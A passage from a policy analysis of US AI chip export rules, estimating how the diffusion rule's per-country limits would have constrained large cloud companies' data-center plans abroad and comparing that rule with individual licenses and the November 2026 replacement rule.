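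A site with new chips would hold more computing power per megawatt. CSIS gives a power density of up to 130 kilowatts per rack for Nvidia's GB200 generation. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 550 chips per megawatt. On CSIS's figures, each chip would count as 2.3 H100-equivalents if it were a B200, or 3.8 if it were the newer GB300, for a total of about 1,260 or 2,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The highest figure is on the high side because it leaves out power for cooling and compares the GB300's TPP, which reflects its fast 4-bit arithmetic, with company totals that Epoch measured at 8 bits.

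The next table applies the lowest and highest rates to two site sizes, assuming that each company had its end-of-2025 total, owned every chip in the new site and had nothing else in the country.

| Company | Share in the country with a 100-megawatt site | Share with a 1-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.5–4.0% | 13–30% |
| Microsoft | 2.1–5.7% | 18–38% |
| Amazon | 2.9–7.7% | 23–46% |
| Oracle | 7.0–17.4% | 43–68% |

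Google and Microsoft could have built a 100-megawatt AI data center in a Tier 2 country without exceeding the per-country limit, and Amazon probably could have too. A one-gigawatt data center would have put all three far over it. To own a gigawatt of AI chips in one Tier 2 country and stay within the limit, a company would have needed between 10.7 million and 30 million H100-equivalents worldwide, while Epoch's figures imply that the whole world had about 20 million.

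If Google's total had doubled every year, it would have reached 10.7 million after about 13 months and 30 million after about 31 months. So for the largest owners, the 7 percent limit would have delayed gigawatt sites in Tier 2 by perhaps one to three years rather than ruling them out.

### Projects in five countries

Google provides the clearest single case. According to CSIS, it was considering a pipeline of 3 gigawatts near the King Salman Energy Park in Saudi Arabia. If all of that held AI chips, at the middle rate of 1,260 per megawatt, it would come to:

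$$3{,}000 \times 1{,}260 \approx 3.8\ \text{million H100-equivalents}$$

Adding these to the 5 million that Google already had gives its share in Saudi Arabia:

$$\frac{3.8}{5.0 + 3.8} \approx 43\%$$

That is six times the limit. Google would have needed about 54 million H100-equivalents worldwide to comply. However, this was a long-term plan, and some of the capacity might have gone to ordinary cloud services, which BIS did not count.

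The table covers other plans in the same way and, for projects with several possible owners, lists who would have had to own the chips. "The four" are Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which together had about 12 million H100-equivalents.

| Project | Announced size | H100-equivalents if all of it was for AI | Share of the owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Saudi Arabia | 3 gigawatts | 2.3–6.3 million | 31–56% |
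| Oracle, Malaysia | $6.5 billion pledge, AI part not stated | At most 260,000–325,000 | At most 21–25% |
| Microsoft, Malaysia | Not stated | Not known | Close to 7%, according to Patel and colleagues |
| Nvidia chips for the Emirates, one year | 500,000 chips | 1.1–1.9 million | 9–14% if the four owned them all |
| Abu Dhabi AI campus | 5 gigawatts | 3.8–10.5 million | 24–47% if the four owned them all |
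| Reliance campus, Jamnagar, India | 3 gigawatts | 2.3–6.3 million | 31–56% if Google owned them all |
| Scala's "AI City", Brazil | 4.75 gigawatts | 3.6–10 million | 42–67% if Google owned them all |
| Saudi–American deals of May 2025 | Over $80 billion pledged, AI part not stated | Not known | Not known |

Spending pledges are a poor guide to computing power. CSIS reports a projected cost of $20 billion to $30 billion for Reliance's 3-gigawatt campus. Patel and colleagues put the cost of about 50,000 H100-equivalents of new chips at around $1 billion. At that price, filling 3 gigawatts with B200 or GB300 chips would cost $75 billion to $126 billion. Either Reliance's figure doesn't cover the chips for the whole site, or most of the site was not for AI. The Saudi total is even less informative, since Egan describes it as cross-border AI investment under several agreements between companies.

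#### Malaysia

With 1 million H100-equivalents elsewhere, Oracle could have put about 75,000 in Malaysia under the 7 percent limit. Those chips would have cost $1.5 billion at Patel and colleagues' price, or $1.9 billion at the $25,000 per H100 that CSIS uses. Oracle would therefore have exceeded the limit if more than about a quarter of its $6.5 billion pledge had gone to AI chips.

Patel and colleagues wrote that Oracle was "way over the limitations". Another TubeGraph summary says the company had planned to put 20 percent of its capacity in Malaysia, which is close to the upper end of the estimate above. But Oracle was also growing fast elsewhere. Its capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025, according to Epoch. A Malaysian site equal to 20 percent of Oracle's chips at the start of 2025 would have been about 6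 percent of its total by the end of the year. If Oracle meant to keep 20 percent of a growing total there, growth would not have lowered Malaysia's share.

Patel and colleagues wrote that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would bring it "right up against the line", so it could not take over capacity that other companies had to give up. In the same article, they wrote that hyperscalers were highly unlikely to run into the 7 or 25 percent limits, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about Microsoft. They may have meant that hyperscalers' existing plans would not exceed the limits. In that case, Microsoft could have legally carried out its plans in Malaysia but could not have built more there until it expanded elsewhere.

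The large companies' combined limit in Malaysia also matters because developers there were counting on tenants. CSIS expected Malaysia to have about 3.5 gigawatts of data-center capacity by 2027, nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. Filling that half would take between 1.3 million and 3.6 million H100-equivalents. At the end of 2025, the four companies' ceilings in Malaysia would have totaled 840,000. To be allowed enough chips to fill the space, they would have needed 18 million to 51 million worldwide, compared with the 12 million they had. If that total had doubled each year for two years, it would have reached 48 million, so they might just have filled the space by 2027 if all four had used their full allowance in Malaysia.

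#### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The May 2025 agreement between the United States and the Emirates conflicts most with the limits. According to Egan, it would let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If the four companies had owned one year's supply, divided in proportion to their size, each would have had between 9 and 14 percent of its computing power in the Emirates. If they had divided it equally, Oracle would have had 22 to 32 percent there and Google 5 to 9 percent.

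Further growth by the four companies would not necessarily have solved this, because chip shipments to the Emirates were also to continue. After two years the Emirates would have had a million chips, equivalent to 2.3 million to 3.8 million H100s even if the hardware had not improved. If the companies had doubled their combined total to 24 million H100-equivalents by then, their ceilings would have totaled about 1.7 million.

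#### India and Brazil

The limits would probably have mattered less at first in India and Brazil. Patel and colleagues describe most AI capacity outside the United States as serving inference and small to medium-sized training jobs, which do not need gigawatt sites. India's growth came largely from American hyperscalers, and several could each have built a site of around 100 megawatts without nearing the 7 percent limit.

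The limits would, however, have affected plans for gigawatt campuses. Scala, a Brazilian developer, chose a site beside a 3-gigawatt substation with plenty of unused wind and hydroelectric power, and Patel and colleagues thought it could hold the world's largest AI cluster if a wealthy enough company wanted one. For some years, the limits would have prevented any single American company from putting a cluster that large there. Scala would have needed several tenants, each taking perhaps 100 to 400 megawatts.

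### Chips that someone else owned

Many of these projects had local partners, and chips that a partner owned would not have counted toward an American company's share. Reliance could have filled its campus with its own chips without affecting Google's or Microsoft's share in India. The same is true of YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate that had agreed to a $4.3 billion project with Nvidia to build supercomputers and AI cloud services.

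The local owner would have needed its own authorization, most likely NVEU status, and would often have been allowed fewer chips than its American partner. CSIS put the NVEU ceiling for 2027 at about 84,400 GB300 chips, while the Emirates deal allows six times as many in a single year.

The Emirates could have had about 1 million H100-equivalents, or some 260,000 GB300 chips, at the end of 2025 if the four American companies had used their full allowances there, one local company had reached its NVEU ceiling of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and other buyers had used up the country allocation. Each further NVEU holder would have added only about 26,000 GB300 chips.

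Tech companies share some AI data centers with developers or investors through joint ventures and special-purpose companies, according to Epoch. If an American company controlled such a venture closely enough to make it a subsidiary, all of the venture's chips would have counted toward its limit, including the partner's portion, whereas none would have counted if it held only a small minority stake. A cloud company near its limit would therefore have had a reason to take the smaller stake, even though BIS might have preferred it to be in control.

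*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that the Biden administration had supported the 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42. Under the diffusion rule, the partnership's chips would have counted toward the limit of whichever partner bought them, either Microsoft's 7 percent or G42's fixed NVEU ceiling.

### Who would have had the least room

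Oracle would have had the least room because it had the fewest chips of the four firms and a large commitment to a single Tier 2 country. Microsoft had more than three times as many chips but was also near its limit in Malaysia. A big campus would have caused more difficulty for Amazon than for Microsoft because Amazon had fewer chips, but none of the analysts identified an Amazon project that would have exceeded the limit.

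Google would have had the most room under the limits, mainly because of its own chips, called TPUs. Without them, its total computing power at the end of 2025 would have been about 1 million H100-equivalents, the same as Oracle's.

The 7 percent limit would have constrained all four companies first. By the location estimates, each was well within the 25 and 50 percent limits, but a single project could use up the 7 percent allowed in one country. The 25 percent limit would have come next for a company that wanted to build in all five countries. Seven percent in each of Malaysia, India, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia adds up to 28 percent, so the company would have had to cut back in the fourth country and would have had no allowance left for Brazil.

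The 50 percent limit on foreign capacity would have been the last to matter. A company with 70 percent of its computing power in the United States could have placed 25 percent in Tier 2 countries, the most allowed there, and the remaining 5 percent in partner countries. Its foreign capacity would still have been 20 points below the limit.

### How companies would probably have responded

The easiest response would have been to spread sites over more countries. Oracle could have divided a planned 20 percent among Malaysia and two other Tier 2 countries. Indonesia was an obvious choice because it had land, renewable power and a new AI campus that its developer could expand to 500 megawatts. Singapore was a much weaker option because it had restricted new data centers since 2019 to save electricity.

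Whether this worked would have depended on the customer. Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk that Oracle's Malaysian capacity was probably for ByteDance and other clients. A customer that rents chips remotely for large jobs may not care whether the chips are in Malaysia or Indonesia.

Other sites would have moved to Tier 1. CSIS expected Australia to gain most. Australia exported energy and had about 3 gigawatts of planned capacity. Colocation companies, whose buildings a cloud company can lease quickly, made up about three quarters of its market. Japan and South Korea were closer to many Asian customers but imported most of their energy. Projects located in Malaysia for its cheap power were less likely to move to Europe, where Negele and colleagues found electricity prices significantly higher than in the United States.

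A third option was to build at home first and abroad later. Patel and colleagues counted more than ten gigawatt-scale campuses due to start up in the United States within two years, and Oracle had leased over 2 gigawatts of American data-center space by January 2025. These projects would have raised the amount of computing the companies could place abroad, though nobody planned them for that purpose. For a company already expanding quickly in the United States, the limits might have affected only the order in which it opened its sites.

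This would have required enough electricity. Rhodium found that over the previous five years the United States had on average added enough generating capacity for 90 terawatt-hours a year beyond the growth in demand. Spread evenly over a year, that is about 10 gigawatts, roughly what all the world's AI chips drew in January 2026. Germany had the next largest surplus among Tier 1 countries, at about a third as much. But a particular site may be unable to get a connection even when the national grid has spare generation, and Patel and colleagues described American growth as increasingly constrained by shortages of power and electrical equipment.

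Companies could also have rented chips instead of owning them, as they already did. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft rented computing power from Oracle and bought more from smaller cloud companies to pass on to its own customers, and that Meta had signed contracts with Google and CoreWeave. Renting from Oracle would have been little use in Malaysia, where Oracle had even less room than Microsoft. Renting from Google would have helped more, but Google might have been reluctant, because every chip it rented to Microsoft there would have used up some of its own 7 percent.

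AI developers that owned few chips would have depended on how much room the limits left their suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says OpenAI used 0.6 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2024, all of it rented, and names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as its main suppliers in 2026. If OpenAI had wanted a large site in Malaysia, two of these three suppliers would have had trouble providing it.

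A company could have stayed within its limits by renting chips from another owner, without reducing the number of chips in a country, but only if that owner had an authorization with unused capacity, and few did. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American hyperscalers, the four plus Meta, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Seven percent of that, the most they could together have owned in any one Tier 2 country, is about 5 percent of the world's total.

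The last possibility was to get the limits changed. Oracle's *America Last* (2025) complained that India and Brazil, two huge markets, were not on the list of partners. It also said that a leaked draft had listed 20 partners, and that Switzerland and Poland had dropped off in the weeks before publication. If BIS had restored those two, a company with a site in either country would have had more room under the 7 and 25 percent limits. Patel and colleagues expected foreign governments to raise the matter with the White House, and thought those in the Middle East would be especially effective. Four months later, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had their own agreements with Washington.

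## How US cloud firms have shipped chips abroad without the limits

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would publish a notice rescinding the diffusion rule, tell its enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime, and write a replacement "in the future", according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Enforcement stopped immediately, but the notice and the replacement took 18 months. During that time, American cloud companies built data centers abroad while the rule was still legally in force.

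### Whether any company held the status

No company is publicly known to have applied for or received UVEU status. BIS would have publicly listed any successful applicant in its regulations, but an application it never decided on could have stayed private.

US cloud companies had little reason to apply quickly for Universal Verified End User status. Until May 15, 2025, they could still ship chips to Malaysia without a license, so the status would have brought security obligations and geographic limits but no new permission. BIS stopped enforcing the rule on May 13, two days before the license requirement was due to begin, so an American company building in Malaysia, India or Brazil never needed the status.

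The Emirates and Saudi Arabia were different because the 2023 controls already required licenses to ship chips there, which a UVEU holder would not have needed. But a company that applied on January 13 and was approved in the planned 30 days would not have received the status until February 12. If it had then given 180 days' notice of a new site, it could not have shipped chips there until August 11, three months after BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

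### A rule in force on paper

The UVEU text remained in the regulations a year and a half after the policy ended. Miller & Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that BIS had still not formally rescinded the rule, and CustomsMobile still listed the data-center conditions when it checked the regulations on August 26, 2026.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the May 13 press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and GAO before they take effect, and it lets Congress overturn them. BIS had sent nothing to either. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), GAO decided on May 12, 2026, that the planned rescission was not yet final enough to review, but that the instruction not to enforce counted as a rule. Commerce had told GAO that the instruction was a matter of internal procedure, but weakened that argument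 by also predicting a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. The government has five years to pursue a violation of the export rules. General Prohibition 10 also forbids companies to use, service or finance goods they know were exported illegally. On a strict reading, a cloud company that sent 10,000 chips to Malaysia without a license in the summer of 2025 broke a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce, and a later administration would have until 2030 to pursue the violation. The company would have a fair defense, since it had relied on a public announcement. UVEU status would in theory have removed the risk, but only if BIS had been willing to process an application under a rule it had said it would not enforce.

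The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS's replacement rule took effect. BIS's summary of that rule does not mention UVEU by name, but it describes a formal rescission of the regulations that implemented the diffusion rule. BIS also amended part 748, which held the UVEU provisions. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the old rule's license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Because of that worldwide reach, BIS can still regulate a shipment of advanced chips from Taiwan to Malaysia.

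### Where companies still needed a license

Once BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, the 2022 and 2023 controls again governed chip exports in practice. Those controls did not cover Malaysia, India, Brazil or Poland, so an American company could send any number of chips to those countries without asking BIS for permission. The company in the earlier example could have bought its 130,000 H100-equivalents for Malaysia without expanding anywhere else.

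The identity of the recipient still mattered, because the 2023 controls also covered companies from China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operated. The diffusion rule had moved the license requirement for these companies to another section of the regulations and merged it with the new worldwide requirement, so exporters asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stopped enforcing it along with the worldwide one. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which BIS issued on May 31, said the requirement was still enforced. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-center operators to stop using chips they already had.

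The 2023 controls and the guidance still let an American company buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ByteDance would have needed a license to buy advanced chips for a Malaysian data center, but not to rent the same chips there from Oracle.

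### Microsoft's licenses for the Emirates

Chip exports to the Emirates required licenses throughout, and Microsoft has disclosed more than most companies about the licenses it received. In a November 2025 statement on its investments there, the company said that licenses from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100. In September 2025, the Commerce Department licensed GB300 chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. Microsoft's licenses were separate from any that its Emirati partner G42 might obtain. Microsoft said it was using the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own.

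An A100 has a TPP of 4,992. If Microsoft compared chips by TPP, the two sets of licenses together come to:

$$\frac{(21{,}500 + 60{,}400) \times 4{,}992}{15{,}800} \approx 25{,}900\ \text{H100-equivalents}$$

That is about 0.7 percent of the 3.5 million that Epoch AI estimates Microsoft owned at the end of 2025. Under the 7 percent limit, Microsoft could have had about 245,000 in the Emirates. Microsoft may have used another measure of equivalence, but even if the true figure were twice as high, the licenses would cover far less than UVEU status would have allowed.

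The September licenses alone cover about 19,100 H100-equivalents, or roughly 5,000 GB300 chips. Under the diffusion rule, Microsoft could have obtained that many with an ordinary license, which would have used a little under two fifths of the Emirates' allocation. So this case is not an example of a company using its freedom from the geographic limits, and the limit that did apply was the quantity on the license.

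The security terms are harder to compare. Microsoft described the safeguards as stringent but did not publish the licenses, and BIS generally keeps license applications confidential. The 19 conditions for a UVEU holder were public, including a ban on windows in server areas. Officials may have asked more or less of Microsoft. In a license, they could also set terms specific to the Emirates, as they had when they pressed G42 to remove its Huawei equipment. BIS had given up the right to add conditions when it first granted UVEU status.

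Microsoft could not plan ahead because it had to apply to the Commerce Department for each new quantity of chips, and it obtained its licenses from two administrations with different approaches to the Gulf. A UVEU holder with 25,900 H100-equivalents in the country could have added more than 200,000 after giving notice of any new sites.

### The November 2026 rule

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the replacement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had promised. Like its predecessor, it is an interim final rule. Its text refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Companies can comment until January 19, 2027.

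BIS restored its earlier destination-based license requirements for the listed country groups, which cover the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS will review applications for the five case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). This is less favorable than the diffusion rule, under which all five would have had a presumption of approval until they reached their caps.

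The new license requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips going to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". The exemption covers a Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft. Read literally, it also covers a firm based in Texas with a parent in Mumbai. BIS's definition of an eligible UVEU applicant was loose in the same way. A Texas firm with a Chinese parent would still need a license under the older controls on Chinese-owned companies.

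According to Morrison Foerster, it is enough for either the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the chips) or the end user to be American. This could help with some of the shared arrangements that UVEU would have ruled out, such as chips that a Malaysian investment fund owns and an American company runs. The American company might count as the end user, and the shipment might then need no license. It is less clear whether a company that only rents computing power from a local owner is also an end user. Developers in Malaysia who want to buy chips and lease them to hyperscalers would benefit from asking BIS about this during the comment period.

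Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exempt American companies file the reports monthly. Morrison Foerster, who give more detail, write that whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips files them. In many cases that would be a chip or server supplier rather than the cloud company. A supplier knows what it shipped to Malaysia but not how many chips its customer owns in the United States, so these reports would not be enough for BIS to work out what share of a company's computing power was in Malaysia.

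Neither BIS's summary nor the law firms' accounts mention a limit on how many chips an American company may send abroad or on the share of its computing power it may keep there. In its summary, BIS attaches only a reporting condition to the exclusion. Under those terms, a company with 1 million H100-equivalents could put its next million in Malaysia.

The exclusion covers only the license requirement for the five countries. An American company can build in India without a license, and in Malaysia without one as long as someone files the reports. It still needs a license to build in the Emirates, so Microsoft's position there has not changed.

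### Limits on Chinese customers

BIS also closed much of the gap that had allowed Chinese companies to rent what they could not buy. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, China included. In H100-equivalents, that is:

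$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

About 200 GB300 chips, fewer than three full racks, would reach the threshold. The requirement applies to data centers in any country, including American-owned ones. It also covers chips already installed if the operator later starts to serve such customers on that scale. An operator that was already doing so when BIS published the rule has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

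For Oracle in Malaysia, this replaces a limit on the size of its site with a limit on whom it serves. Oracle can now spend its whole $6.5 billion pledge on chips there, but it would then need a license to rent more than about 0.3 percent of them to ByteDance. An exception covers commercial recommender systems, which select what a shopper or social media user sees next. Selecting videos for TikTok users would presumably qualify, but training a language model would not. EconoTimes reports that the computing must be used only for recommendations and that reporting requirements apply here too.

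Spreading chips over several countries is the easiest way to meet the 7 percent limit, but it would not help much with this one, because BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Large cloud companies commonly run their sites that way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and that they use the comment period to raise the issue of how BIS counts linked sites.

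The firm also warns that BIS made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. BIS's advice from 2009 and 2014 supported the operators, so a dispute over past rentals would be awkward for the agency.

The 2026 control applies to far fewer nationalities than the UVEU condition on renting out computing power to train controlled models, but it covers almost any use of the chips and begins at a much smaller scale. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations.

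### The three designs compared

| | UVEU | Individual license, as in the Emirates | 2026 exclusion for five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1 | Any company may apply | Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States |
| Limit on quantity | None fixed | The quantity on the license | None mentioned |
| Limit on place | 25, 7 and 50 percent shares | The destination on the license | No shares mentioned; covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
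| Security conditions | 19 published conditions, including FedRAMP High standards | Set case by case, usually unpublished | None mentioned for the exclusion itself; separate duty to check customers |
| Tier 1 companies from outside the United States | Eligible, without the 50 percent limit | May apply | Not eligible; need a license |
| What the government learns | All of the group's advanced chips, by facility, twice a year | The planned shipment and use, plus any reports the license requires | Monthly reports from the exporter or whoever transfers the chips |

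Companies from the partner countries have lost the most from the change. A Canadian cloud company with UVEU status could have built data centers in Malaysia on terms at least as good as an American company's. It now needs a license to build there, while its American competitor does not. It can still build in India or Poland without one. BIS said it added the requirement because of the risk of diversion, but it had chosen Canada as a partner in January 2025 partly because of Canada's measures against diversion. BIS does not explain in its summary why a Canadian owner in Malaysia is a greater risk than an American one.

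Local companies may be even worse off. Singapore's government said it was discussing the rule with US officials and exploring ways to give companies in Singapore "trusted access" to advanced chips and computing. In the meantime, a Singaporean company that cannot get a license can rent from an American cloud company that does not need one. The exclusion therefore gives American cloud companies the gatekeeper role that Biden officials wanted for them, without limiting how much they can build.

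Under the 2026 exclusion, BIS relies mainly on a company's nationality instead of proof that its sites are secure. This saves BIS and the companies a great deal of work, and it may make little difference to security at Microsoft or Google, which have strong reasons of their own to protect their data centers. Nationality is a weaker safeguard for a small American firm with no record of running data centers, and BIS might now learn of such a firm only from an entry in a supplier's report.

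The government still uses a percentage limit for some chip exports. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for licensing certain chips for China. One is that a seller's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed 50 percent of what it ships to customers in the United States. Like the UVEU limits, this ties the amount a company may send abroad to the amount it supplies at home. But it applies to a chipmaker's sales to China, and does not restrict where an American cloud company puts its own chips.
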